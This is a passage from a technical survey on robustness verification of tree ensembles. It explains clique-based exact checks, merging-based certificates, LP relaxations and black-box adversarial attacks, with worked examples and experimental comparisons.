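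A smaller ball gives a smaller graph. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) gives an example with three trees that split on age, height and body mass index. For a person with age 60, height 180 and body mass index 21, and a distance of 5, only one leaf of each tree is within reach, so the graph is a single clique and no search is needed.

### Why pairs of boxes are enough

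An edge concerns only two leaves, whereas a valid tuple needs a single input that reaches all K leaves. For most shapes, overlap in pairs does not guarantee a common point. Three sticks laid out as a triangle overlap at the corners, but no point lies under all three. Axis-parallel boxes are different, and the method depends on this lemma:

*If every two of the boxes B1, …, BK overlap, then all K boxes have a point in common, and their intersection is again a box.*

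The proof handles each axis separately. On a given axis, each box is an interval (l, r]. Let L be the largest of the K left ends and R the smallest of the K right ends. If L and R belong to the same box, then L < R because the box is not empty. If they belong to different boxes, then L < R because two boxes can overlap only if the left end of each lies below the right end of the other. The interval (L, R] is therefore not empty, and it lies inside all K intervals. Together, the intervals from every axis form a box that lies inside all K boxes.

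For instance, the left leaf of T1, the right leaf of T2 and the middle leaf of T4 have the intervals (−∞, 6], (4, ∞) and (4, 6] in x1. The largest left end is 4 and the smallest right end is 6, so the three share the interval (4, 6].

It follows that the valid tuples are exactly the K-cliques. If a tuple is valid, some allowed input lies in all K leaf boxes. Each of these boxes then meets the ball, so each leaf is a node, and every two boxes share that input, so every two nodes have an edge. Conversely, suppose that K nodes form a clique. Their boxes overlap in pairs, and each of them overlaps the ball, which is also a box. The lemma applies to all K + 1 boxes and gives a point that lies in the ball and in every leaf. (The ball includes its left ends, unlike the leaf boxes, but the argument is the same.)

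Verification has now become a question about the graph: is there a K-clique whose leaf values add up to more than 0? At ε = 2, only six of the 24 tuples are cliques:

| Part of the ball | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 4, x2 ≤ 6 | −2 | +2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| x1 ≤ 4, x2 > 6 | −2 | +2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 < x1 ≤ 6, x2 ≤ 6 | −2 | −2 | −1 | +1 | −4 |
| 4 < x1 ≤ 6, x2 > 6 | −2 | −2 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
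| x1 > 6, x2 ≤ 6 | +2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| x1 > 6, x2 > 6 | +2 | −2 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The best score is −1, so the input is robust at this distance. At ε = 4.5, the ball also reaches the T3 leaf with value +3, and the graph has nine cliques. Two of them score +1, and any point of the ball in either clique's box, such as (4, 9.2), is an adversarial example.

### Folding in one tree at a time

Chen and colleagues list the cliques with a short algorithm. It compares each node of the first tree with each node of the second. Whenever two boxes overlap, it stores the pair and their intersection. By the lemma, this intersection is itself a box, so the algorithm can treat the pair as a single node. It then compares the stored pairs with the nodes of the third tree, and continues until it has included all K trees.

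On the small example at ε = 2, this takes 28 comparisons:

| Tree folded in | Comparisons | Cliques kept |
|---|---|---|
| T2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 |
| T3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 |
| T4 | 6 × 3 = 18 | 6 |

The order of the trees changes the number of comparisons but not the result. Merging T4 before T3 reduces the total to 4 + 9 + 6 = 19 comparisons, because T4 conflicts with the trees already merged and does not increase the number of cliques, while T3 doubles it.

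Two properties make this faster than a general clique search. First, the folding algorithm compares a new leaf only with the stored box, because by the lemma a leaf overlaps every member of a clique exactly when it overlaps their intersection. In an arbitrary graph, the search would have to check for an edge between the new node and every member. Second, the algorithm drops incompatible pairs immediately. Finding all cliques of three nodes in a general graph with three parts takes time proportional to the product of the part sizes. The folding algorithm takes that long only if every leaf of the first tree overlaps every leaf of the second, which is unlikely in practice.

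VoTE also extends partial tuples, but it follows one chain of leaves at a time, whereas the folding algorithm keeps every partial clique in memory until the next tree. Later methods search the partial cliques selectively, starting with the most promising.

### Boxicity and the cost of an exact answer

If each of K trees has at most n leaves, there are at most n^K ways to choose one leaf from each tree, and hence at most n^K cliques. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) reaches the same limit without a graph by merging the forest into a single tree. It puts a copy of the second tree on every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third on every leaf of the result, and so on.

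The number of features, d, also limits the number of K-cliques. The graph has at most m = Kn nodes, and their boxes have at most 2m ends on each axis. These ends divide the space into a grid of roughly (2m)^d cells. All points in a cell lie in the same boxes, so each cell accounts for at most one K-clique.

Graph theorists express this through boxicity, which Fred Roberts introduced in 1969. The boxicity of a graph is the smallest number of dimensions in which its nodes can be drawn as axis-parallel boxes so that two boxes overlap exactly when an edge joins their nodes. The leaf boxes form such a drawing in d dimensions, so the graph of a tree ensemble has a boxicity of at most d.

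The graph of the small example has boxicity 2. Intervals on a line cannot represent it. The two nodes of T3 have no edge between them, so their intervals would be separated by a gap. The right leaf of T1 and the left leaf of T2 each have edges to both nodes of T3, so their intervals would both cover the gap and overlap each other, even though these two leaves have no edge between them.

Chandran, Francis and Sivadasan, in *Geometric representation of graphs in low dimension using axis parallel boxes*, note that a graph with m nodes and boxicity k has only O((2m)^k) maximal cliques (cliques that no further node can join), so the largest clique can be found in polynomial time when k is fixed. This may not help for an arbitrary graph, because its boxicity can be as high as m/2, and even deciding whether it is at most 2 is NP-complete. Tree ensembles avoid the second problem because their boxes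 are already known.

Putting the two limits together, Chen and colleagues state that exact verification takes

min{ O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d) }

time. This is polynomial in the size of the trees if the number of trees is fixed, and polynomial in both the number and the size of the trees if the number of features is fixed. It does not contradict the NP-completeness proof, because the 3-SAT construction uses one tree per clause and one feature per variable, so both exponents grow with the problem.

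There is good evidence that neither exponent can be removed altogether. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study the closely related question of whether a prediction stays the same when some features keep their values and the rest vary freely. For tree ensembles, this problem is coNP-complete even when every tree has constant size, but it is solvable in polynomial time for a small, fixed number of trees. They also show that it is coW[1]-hard in the number of trees, by reducing the search for a clique in a K-partite graph to it. An algorithm that keeps K out of the exponent of n is therefore very unlikely to exist.

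The evidence for the number of features, d, comes from the depth problem in geometry, which is to find the point that lies in the most boxes out of a collection of N. *Combinatorial Designs Meet Hypercliques* (2023) reports that the best algorithms need about N^(d/2) steps, and that a conditional lower bound rules out much faster combinatorial algorithms (roughly, those that avoid fast matrix multiplication). Any such collection can be written as a tree ensemble by turning each box into a tree with at most 2d splits, in which the leaf for the inside of the box is worth 1 and the other leaves are worth 0. The ensemble's highest score is then the largest number of boxes that contain the same point, so the exponent for tree ensembles must also grow with d, though perhaps only half as fast as in the theorem.

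Applied to ordinary models from the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the two limits give these numbers:

| Dataset | Trees K | Leaves per tree n, at most | Features d | n^K | (2Kn)^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 64 | 10 | 10^7 | 10^27 |
| diabetes | 20 | 32 | 8 | 10^30 | 10^25 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 256 | 28 | 10^722 | 10^145 |
| webspam | 100 | 256 | 254 | 10^241 | 10^1196 |

Only the breast-cancer model, which has four trees, has a limit small enough for a computer to work through. The diabetes model's eight features make its limit too large, though still far below that of a general method. The classic Bron–Kerbosch algorithm for listing cliques takes O(3^(m/3)) steps in the worst case for a graph with m nodes, or about 10^102 for the diabetes model's 640 possible leaves.

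These limits can be far too high. In the small example, where K = 4, n = 4 and d = 2, the limits are 256 and 1,024, but the true number of cliques over the whole plane is twelve. A small ball lowers the true number further, because a feature matters only if at least one of its thresholds is within ε of the input's value. If only 20 of an image's 784 pixels have a threshold within ε, with one threshold each, there are at most 2^20 cliques, or about a million. With 100 such pixels, there could be about 10^30.

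Exact enumeration is therefore practical for a few trees, a few features or a very small ε. For larger models, Chen and colleagues compute bounds from the same graph without listing all its K-cliques.

### More than two classes

For models with more than two classes, Chen and colleagues compare the correct class with one other class at a time, so ten classes require nine comparisons, each with its own graph. In a boosted model with K trees per class, each graph has 2K parts, and the search is for a clique in which the other class outscores the correct one.

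This correctly determines whether any misclassification is possible. Ignoring ties, an input is misclassified exactly when at least one other class outscores the correct one, and one of the nine graphs will contain that case.

It can fail when an attacker wants one particular wrong class. That class must then outscore all the others at the same input, while each graph compares only two classes. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, demonstrate the problem with a random forest of three trees and three classes:

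| Age | Height | Body mass index | Total for class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 175 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 |
| 32 | 201 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 |

Both pairwise searches succeed, because class 0 beats class 1 at the lower height and class 2 at the greater height. But class 0 can beat class 1 only below a height of 200 and class 2 only at 200 or above, so the forest never predicts class 0 and the attack is impossible.

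Devos and colleagues measured how often this matters on seven datasets, using about 136,000 combinations of an input and a target class. They counted a case as inconclusive if every pairwise search succeeded but none of the returned inputs belonged to the target class. On the six real datasets, this happened in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for random forests.

These incorrect results arise only for attacks that target a chosen class and do not affect the distance to the nearest misclassified input, so the paper is too broad in attributing them to robustness checking in general. Even for a chosen class, a negative answer remains valid, because a target that cannot score higher than one of its rivals anywhere in the ball cannot be predicted there. The pairwise method errs only when it treats separate successes against individual rivals as a successful attack.

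Handling all classes at once avoids the error, but boosted models then require a search over C × K trees instead of 2K. On MNIST, their average time rose from under 0.01 to 0.84 seconds. For random forests, the time stayed about the same, at 1.1 seconds, because each tree already holds values for every class.

### Any box of allowed inputs

The proof of the clique equivalence uses only the fact that the ball is a box, so Chen and colleagues can replace the ball with any other box B and keep the leaves that meet B. The allowed range can then differ between features, extend further up than down, or be a single value for a feature that an attacker cannot change.

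The clique search can test a single feature by letting it take any value while the others stay fixed. In the four-tree ensemble, a free x1 gives three cliques, with scores −3, −4 and −3, so x1 cannot change the class of (5,5) on its own. A free x2 gives four cliques, with scores −4, −2, 0 and +1, so x2 can change it. These graphs are easy to search even in a model with thousands of features. Because only one feature varies, every leaf box is in effect an interval on a line, and the number of cliques is at most one more than the number of thresholds for that feature.

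Chen and colleagues ran this test on MNIST images. For each pixel, they computed a distance within which changing that pixel alone provably does not alter the prediction. Some pixels could take any value from black to white without effect. In a model with ordinary training, the guaranteed distance was very small for some pixels, but this was less of a problem in a model trained to resist adversarial changes.

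A feature's usual importance score is the average improvement from the splits that use it. That score is the same for every input, whereas the single-pixel distance depends on the image and comes with a proof. The usual score also marks more pixels as important.

A feature that is unimportant when tested alone can still matter in combination with others. x1 is unimportant under this test, yet if x1 changes too, x2 has to move a distance of only 4 instead of 7.

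The opposite test fixes a set of features and frees all the rest. If no clique then has the wrong sign, the fixed features alone guarantee the prediction. Chen and colleagues call these anchor features. In the small example, x2 is an anchor for (5,5). Bassan and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of fixed features guarantees the prediction is coNP-complete, and the problem becomes harder as the number of free features grows.

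A box cannot represent a rule that links features. In the intrusion-detection study, for example, the minimum of a quantity could not exceed its mean, and the inputs that satisfy this rule lie on one side of a slanted line. An integer program can include such a rule as another constraint, but the clique equivalence no longer holds.

### Where the lemma fails

The L1 ball isn't a box either. In two dimensions it is a square standing on one corner. Wang and colleagues point out that pairwise overlap among the leaf boxes and the ball then no longer guarantees a point common to all of them.

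The L1 ball of radius 1.5 around (5, 5) meets the leaf of T1 with x1 > 6 at (6.2, 5) and the leaf of T3 with 6 < x2 ≤ 9 at (5, 6.2). Both leaves contain (7, 7), so each pair of these three sets has a common point. But any point in both leaves exceeds (5, 5) by more than 1 in each feature, so its L1 distance from (5, 5) is more than 2 and it lies outside the ball.

The graph for this ball has the same nine nodes and six cliques as the graph for ε = 2 in L-infinity. The two cliques in which x2 is above 6 and x1 lies outside the middle interval correspond to no allowed input. They also have the highest score, −1. The highest score an allowed input can reach is −2.

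Wang and colleagues fix the method by adding a step. After listing the cliques, they compute the distance from the original input to each clique's box in the chosen norm, and drop the cliques that are too far away. Each check takes time proportional to the number of features. In the example, the boxes of the two false cliques are at an L1 distance of 2, so this step removes them.

Skipping this step can cause false alarms but not missed adversarial examples, because every valid tuple is still a clique. If the leaf of T3 between 6 and 9 were worth +3 instead of +1, the two false cliques would score +1 and make the input look vulnerable, although no allowed input would score above 0.

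## Approximate certificates by merging trees, 2019 to 2020

Let v* be the highest score of any K-clique at distance ε. The input is safe if v* is at most 0, so any upper bound on v* that is at most 0 proves safety. Chen and colleagues compute upper bounds from the same graph without listing every clique, and can tighten them with more computation time.

A bound above 0 means "unknown". A larger ε can only add leaves to the graph and raise the bound, so the usual binary search finds the certificate, which is the largest ε at which the bound is at most 0.

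### The single-level bound

The simplest bound takes the best reachable leaf of each tree and adds up their values:

v* ≤ max V1 + max V2 + … + max VK

Here max Vk is the highest leaf value in part k of the graph. The bound is sound because a K-clique contains one reachable leaf from each tree, and no leaf has a value above the highest in its tree. Computing the bound takes one pass over the leaves, of which the 100-tree webspam model has at most 25,600.

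In the four-tree ensemble at ε = 2, the best reachable leaves have values 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the bound is 6, while v* is −1. The bound is loose because no single input can reach all of these leaves. T1's leaf requires x1 > 6, T2's requires x1 ≤ 4, and T4's requires x1 to be in the interval in between.

The resulting certificate is 1. At that distance, T1's right leaf and the higher leaves of T3 are still unreachable, and the sum is −2 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 0. Just beyond that distance, the sum rises to 6.

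### The path bound

A tighter bound puts the trees in a fixed order and uses only the edges between neighbouring trees. It is the highest total on any path that follows these edges and visits one leaf per tree. This is an upper bound on v* because the leaves of a K-clique all have edges to one another and so form such a path. A path may not form a K-clique, since two of its leaves may conflict if their trees are not neighbours.

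Dynamic programming finds the best path without listing them all. For each leaf i, it stores the best total of any path that ends there:

d(i) = v(i) + the largest d(j) among leaves j of the previous tree that overlap i

In the order T1, T2, T3, T4, the stored totals at ε = 2 are:

| Tree | Leaves in reach | Best path total at each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | −2, +2 | −2, 2 |
| T2 | +2, −2 | 0, 0 |
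| T3 | −1, +1 | −1, 1 |
| T4 | −2, +1, −2 | −1, 2, −1 |

The bound is 2. T1 and T2 can no longer contribute +2 each, but T3 overlaps everything, so the path loses the value of x1 when it passes through T3.

The bound depends on the order of the trees. In the order T1, T3, T2, T4, the method loses information between T1 and T2, and the bound rises to 3. In the order T2, T4, T1, T3, the bound is −1, which is the exact value. Each leaf of T4 is compatible with only one leaf of T2 and one of T1, so placing T4 between them rules out every conflict.

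The path bound is never worse than the single-level bound, but computing it requires comparing leaves in pairs. With K trees of n leaves each, there are up to (K − 1)n² comparisons, or about 6.5 million for the webspam model.

### Multi-level merging

To take more conflicts into account, Chen and colleagues divide the trees into groups of T and list the cliques inside each group. As in the folding algorithm, each clique becomes one node whose value is the sum of its leaf values. This leaves a smaller graph of about K/T parts, which the same procedure can merge again. After L levels, each part covers up to T^L of the original trees. A single-level or path bound on the remaining graph completes the calculation.

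Merging is sound because it keeps every valid tuple. If we divide the leaves of any K-clique in the original graph by group, the leaves within each group form a clique, so they appear as one of the new nodes. These new nodes share a common point, so they have edges to one another. The original K-clique is therefore still present in the merged graph with the same score, and a bound on that graph covers it.

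Merging also never worsens the single-level bound, since the value of a clique inside a group cannot exceed the sum of the best leaf values of the group's trees. Once one group remains, the bound equals v*. Stopping after any earlier level still gives a valid certificate, so this is an anytime algorithm.

With T = 2, the method first splits the four-tree ensemble into the groups (T1, T2) and (T3, T4). At ε = 2, the best clique in the first group has value 0, because the two +2 leaves conflict. The best clique in the second has value 2, so the bound is 0 + 2 = 2. Merging the two groups at a second level lowers the bound to −1.

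Grouping T1, T2 and T4 is already exact without including T3. These three trees all test x1, and their best joint value is −2. T3 tests only x2 and can add at most 1, whatever the value of x1. For comparison, the methods give these results:

| Method | Bound at ε = 2 | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-level | 6 | 1 |
| Path, order T1, T3, T2, T4 | 3 | 1 |
| Path, order T1, T2, T3, T4 | 2 | 1 |
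| Path, order T2, T4, T1, T3 | −1 | 4 |
| Groups (T1, T2) and (T3, T4) | 2 | 1 |
| The same groups, then a path bound | −1 | 4 |
| Groups (T1, T2, T4) and (T3) | −1 | 4 |

Lowering the bound from 6 to 2 does not improve the certificate, because both numbers are above 0. Combining pairs with a path bound is exact here because only two groups remain. A path through them is a pair of overlapping boxes, so by the lemma all four leaves have a common point.

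The computation needed for merging depends mostly on group size. With 256 leaves per tree, a pair of trees can have up to about 65,000 cliques and a group of four up to 4.3 billion, though the actual numbers are often far smaller.

### How close the certificates came to r*

Chen and colleagues tested merging on XGBoost models for nine datasets, using up to 500 inputs from each. For each dataset, they trained one standard model and one with a method that accounts for worst-case perturbations. They set T between 2 and 4, and one to three levels of merging were usually enough.

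They compared the certificates with exact values from the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues. As a baseline, they also solved the program's linear programming (LP) relaxation, which lets the whole-number variables take fractional values and is the starting point for branch and bound. The relaxation's optimum never exceeds r*, so it is also a certificate.

The table gives the average certificate from each method as a fraction of the average r*. Merging here ends with the single-level bound.

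| Dataset | Trees | Merging, standard model | LP, standard model | Merging, robust model | LP, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| covtype* | 80 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| diabetes | 20 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST* | 200 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| HIGGS* | 300 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
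| MNIST* | 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| webspam | 100 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

For the four datasets with an asterisk, the MILP and LP averages cover 50 inputs, because each input took so long. The merging averages cover 500, so these ratios compare averages over different sets of inputs. The perfect score for the standard MNIST model is therefore less certain than the 0.99 for breast-cancer.

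Merging was also much faster than the exact solver. On the standard HIGGS model, a certificate took 1.3 seconds on average, while the exact answer took 68 minutes, about 3,000 times as long. The smallest speedup on a standard model was 3.4 times, for diabetes. (The paper lists a speedup of 4.6 times for ijcnn1, but its reported times of 4.64 and 0.101 seconds give 46.) The LP relaxation saved little time, taking 50 minutes per input on HIGGS, and gave a much weaker certificate.

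On the robust MNIST model, Chen and colleagues reached a verified accuracy of 78% at ε = 0.2. Certification took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the exact solver. The model classifies 98% of unaltered test images correctly. About 20% of the images are therefore classified correctly but not proven safe at that distance, though some of them may be safe.

Part of the speedup depends on what the exact solver has to find. According to *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, the MILP runs about 100 times faster on average if it only has to decide whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed ε. Merging would also be faster, since it would need one check instead of the ten in a binary search. If the MILP sped up as much on the models of Chen and colleagues, the advantage of merging would shrink roughly tenfold.

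Ending with the path bound made the certificates slightly tighter, but sometimes took much longer. On the standard HIGGS model, the average certificate rose from 0.0022 to 0.0023, while the time rose from 1.3 to 22 seconds. But on the robust covtype model, two levels of merging followed by a path bound gave 0.035 in 3.7 seconds, while three levels without it gave 0.032 in 4.8 seconds.

Chen and colleagues also varied the group size T and the number of levels L on two models of 20 trees. Larger groups gave better certificates, and the certificates converged to r* as L increased.

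### Why the LP relaxation is so loose

In the four-tree ensemble, the relaxed optimum of 1.5 comes from setting both p4 (x1 ≤ 4) and p6 (x1 ≤ 6) to one half. These values could describe a mixture of two inputs, one with x1 at most 4 and the other with x1 above 6. Neither reaches T4's middle leaf, so T4 should contribute −2. But the constraints allow the middle leaf a weight of one half, which raises T4's contribution to −0.5.

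*Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations* (Biggs and Perakis, 2023) shows that a closely related program has this flaw even for a single tree with two splits on one feature. It proposes extra constraints that remove such fractional solutions when a tree splits more than once on a feature. In the small example, requiring every tree to match a genuine mixture of inputs would raise the relaxed optimum from 1.5 to 4, the exact answer.

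Such constraints help most when there are few features. Biggs and Perakis prove that one version removes all fractional corner solutions for an ensemble with a single feature, but it does not do so in general. They mention robustness checks as one use for the tighter relaxations. The poor results in the table are therefore evidence against the plain relaxation, and a better formulation might do well on models with few features.

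### Exact checks for stumps and a bound for training

For ensembles of stumps, the feature-by-feature check from *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* makes merging unnecessary in L-infinity. For each feature, the check sorts the thresholds of the stumps that test that feature. It then moves through the values within ε of the original, updating the sum of those stumps at each threshold and keeping the most harmful sum. Adding these sums across features gives the worst score in the ball. For K stumps, this takes on the order of K log K steps.

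The minimal perturbation comes from repeating the check just beyond each threshold distance, from the smallest up, until the class changes. This takes K² log K steps at most. On the four-tree ensemble, the procedure gives:

| Distance | Worst sum for x1 | Worst sum for x2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| just over 1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| just over 4 | −2 | +3 | +1 |

Two checks are enough to find that r* is 4. On stump ensembles for eight datasets, the method was between 45 and 5,655 times faster than a MILP solver at computing the exact error under attack. For the 1,990 test images of 2s and 6s, the method took 48 milliseconds and the solver took 14.5 seconds.

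For deeper trees, the paper uses the single-level bound, which has one term per tree. This suits boosting because the earlier terms stay the same when training adds a tree, so only the new term has to be calculated. Training can therefore minimise a bound on the worst-case loss without calling an exact solver.

The bound is much tighter for models trained this way. The next table compares it with the exact robust error, which is the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies either as they are or after some change within ε. All the models are boosted trees of depth 4.

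| Dataset | ε | Standard model, exact | Standard model, bound | Robust model, exact | Robust model, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2% | 61.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 90.7% | 96.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 89.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

The thresholds help to explain this difference. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white (0 or 1). Almost all thresholds in the robust model for 2s and 6s lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so changing such a pixel by 0.3 cannot move it across them. The perturbation can therefore reach few leaves, which limits the possible conflicts between trees. The standard model, by contrast, has many thresholds close to 0 and 1.

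The gap is larger on the full MNIST task with ten classes. The bound on the robust error was 15.8%, computed in 4.6 seconds for the whole test set. The exact robust error was 12.5%, and the solver took 5.5 days to compute it.

### Certificates for other norms

The shared budget in L1 and L2 makes some problems harder than in L-infinity. Wang and colleagues summarise the difficulty of exact verification by norm:

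| Model | L-infinity | L0 | L1, L2 and other finite p > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear | linear | linear |
| Stump ensemble | polynomial | close to linear | NP-complete |
| Tree ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Under L0, the attacker may change k features by any amount. For stumps, the method computes the most that each feature can change the score on its own and adds up the k largest changes. In the four-tree ensemble, the largest changes are 1 for x1 and 5 for x2, so changing x2 alone is enough to flip the class.

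Wang and colleagues applied this check to stump ensembles trained for L-infinity robustness. With one feature free to change, the error was 26% on MNIST 2s and 6s, 96% on breast-cancer and 100% on diabetes. These figures are exact, so robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness in another.

The proof that verifying stumps is hard under L1 turns each item in a knapsack problem into a feature with one stump. The item's weight becomes the distance to the threshold, and its value becomes the change in score from crossing it. Choosing which thresholds to cross within a total distance of ε is then the same as choosing which items to pack.

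A dynamic program gives an approximate answer by dividing the budget into small steps and going through the features one by one, storing the worst score for each amount used so far. To remain sound, it rounds the amount each feature uses down to a whole number of steps, so a feature can move by up to one step more than is counted. The program still covers every real attack, so its result can only overstate how much an attack can worsen the score.

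In the small example, where r* in L1 is 5, steps of 0.4 give a certificate of 4.8. Steps of 0.5 give 5, because the required moves of 1 and 4 are whole multiples of the step. On five real datasets, the method's error bound was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact figure, and the method ran 40 to 120 times faster than the MILP.

For general trees, Wang and colleagues apply their distance check within each group, dropping the cliques whose joint box is too far from the input. (The paper's pseudocode for this check has its two return values swapped, and taken literally it would keep the distant cliques and drop the near ones.)

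Grouping the trees loosens the bound in a new way, because each group can use the whole budget. The groups (T1, T2, T4) and (T3) gave the exact answer in L-infinity. In L1 with ε = 4.5, the first group can reach −2 by moving x1 by 1, and T3 can reach +3 by moving x2 by just over 4. The bound is therefore +1, although the two moves together exceed 4.5. These groups certify a distance of only 4, and certifying 5 requires merging T3 with the other trees.

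This hardly mattered in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. On ensembles of 20 trees, two levels of merging in groups of three gave the same L1 error as the MILP on four of five datasets, and 8.8% instead of 8.6% on the fifth. The speedups were modest, between 2 and 8 times. The models were small and trained for robustness, so the results provide little evidence about large standard models.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) later got stronger guarantees for stumps by changing the model. The new model predicts the class that the original ensemble gives most often when random noise is added to the input. If a class has probability p above one half under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the new model's prediction cannot change within an L2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal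 distribution function. Methods of this kind usually estimate p from many random samples. For stumps, each feature contributes independently to the ensemble's sum, so dynamic programming can compute p exactly.

On MNIST 2s and 6s at an L2 distance of 0.8, this raised verified accuracy from Wang and colleagues' 23.0% to 89.6%. Both the training and the certificate differed, so the gain does not come from better verification alone.

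The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. In the four-tree ensemble with σ = 4, noise around (5,5) gives the negative class with probability about 0.865, so the certified L2 distance is about 4.4, but the original ensemble has an adversarial example just over 4.12 away. Merging remains relevant for general tree ensembles, which this method does not cover.

### Where merging stalls

Devos and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the merging algorithm. One is that it improves its certificate in a few large steps. Merging groups in pairs gives at most seven levels for 100 trees, and the work can grow exponentially from one level to the next. The algorithm often runs out of time or memory after a few levels, and the unfinished level contributes nothing to the certificate.

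The algorithm also cannot prioritize the merges that tighten the bound. In the small example, merging T1 with T2 lowers their joint maximum from 4 to 0. Merging T3 with T4 requires more comparisons but leaves their maximum at 2, because the trees test different features and never conflict. The algorithm does both merges at the same level, and on a large model many merges may have no effect on the bound.

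Merging produces a concrete adversarial example only if it runs to completion. At ε = 4.5, adversarial examples exist, and the groups (T1, T2) and (T3, T4) give a bound of 4. But the best node of the second group requires x1 to be between 4 and 6, while the best nodes of the first require it to be outside that interval. No input reaches a best node in both groups, so the bound does not lead to an adversarial example. At ε = 2, the same groups also give a positive bound, even though no adversarial example exists.

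## Searching for concrete adversarial inputs, 2018 to 2020

Certificates give only a lower bound on r*. The integer program finds the nearest adversarial example but can take minutes or even an hour per input on large models. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups developed faster searches that return an adversarial example but do not guarantee that it is the nearest.

The score is a step function, so these searches need a guide other than its gradient. They differ mainly in the information they require about the model. Some use only the predicted class, some also use the score, and some use the trees' thresholds and leaf values.

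### Attacks that see only the predicted class

An attacker who sees only predicted classes can still measure how far away the decision boundary is in a given direction. A binary search along the line from the original input to any input of the other class finds a crossing, and twenty steps locate it to within about a millionth of the line's length.

OPT, which Cheng and colleagues released in 2018, searches for the direction with the nearest crossing. Let g(θ) be the distance from the original input x to the boundary in direction θ, where θ has length 1:

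g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 such that f(x + λθ) ≠ f(x)

The smallest value of g over all directions is r* in the L2 norm. The score of a tree ensemble changes in jumps, but g mostly changes gradually as the direction turns. OPT can therefore try a few nearby directions, estimate how g changes, and turn towards smaller values. Computing each value of g requires a full binary search. SignOPT, OPT's successor from 2020, avoids most of this work by testing a single point at the current distance in the new direction to check whether the turn shortens the distance.

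HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright published in 2019, starts from a point on the decision boundary. It makes many small random moves from there, records which land in the other class, and uses the results to estimate the direction that leads most directly into that class. It then takes a step in that direction and runs a binary search back towards the original input.

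All three attacks judge a move by its immediate surroundings, and the boundary of a tree ensemble has corners that make this misleading. The four-tree ensemble has one straight above (5,5). These directions all lead upwards and lean more and more to the right:

| Change in x1 per unit of x2 | Boundary crossing | g, in L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 12) | 7.00 |
| 1/10 | (5.7, 12) | 7.03 |
| 1/7 | (6, 12) | 7.07 |
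| 1/5 | (6, 10) | 5.10 |
| 1/4 | (6, 9) | 4.12 |
| 1/2 | (7, 9) | 4.47 |

A search that begins straight up starts at a distance of 7, and tilting the direction slightly to either side increases the distance. The distance must rise by 0.07 before the search can reach the best direction, so a search that takes small steps and accepts only improvements never gets there. HopSkipJump also gets stuck. Near (5,12), a random move of less than 1 changes the class only by changing x2, so the attack steps straight up and the binary search returns it to where it was.

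These attacks also need many runs of the model. Zhang and colleagues count 200 per iteration for SignOPT and between 100 and 632 for HopSkipJump. But the attacks work on any classifier, including one behind a web interface that returns only a class.

### Random moves to the edge of the allowed box

Andriushchenko and Hein describe the Cube attack in an appendix to *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*. Cube needs the score as well as the class, and it works at a fixed L-infinity distance ε. In every round it selects each feature with probability one half by default, and moves each selected feature up or down by 2ε. It then clips the result to the allowed box, so every feature that moved ends up exactly ε above or below its original value. Cube keeps the new input if it has a worse score for the correct class, and otherwise returns to the previous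 one.

With ε = 4.5, each feature of (5, 5) can only stay at 5 or move to 0.5 or 9.5. Raising x2 alone gives (5, 9.5) and improves the attacker's score from −4 to 0. Cube keeps this change because the score improved, although the class has not changed yet. A later round that moves x1 in either direction raises the score to +1, and the attack succeeds.

Cube never tries a value strictly between the original and the end of the range. Suppose the leaf of T3 above 12 had the value −1 instead of +4. An attack with ε = 8 would then always skip the adversarial rectangles between 9 and 12 and fail, although r* would still be 4. Andriushchenko and Hein acknowledge this restriction but consider such cases unlikely because the boxes they use are small. They also found that the error Cube causes is close to the exact robust error, and they used ten rounds of Cube to produce examples for adversarial training.

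The argument is weaker where adversarial examples are far away. Zhang and colleagues tested Cube on the breast-cancer model, whose average r* is 0.222. Cube's average distance was 0.530, larger than that of either label-only attack. They call the method unreliable on that dataset but do not test why.

### Regions that contain training data

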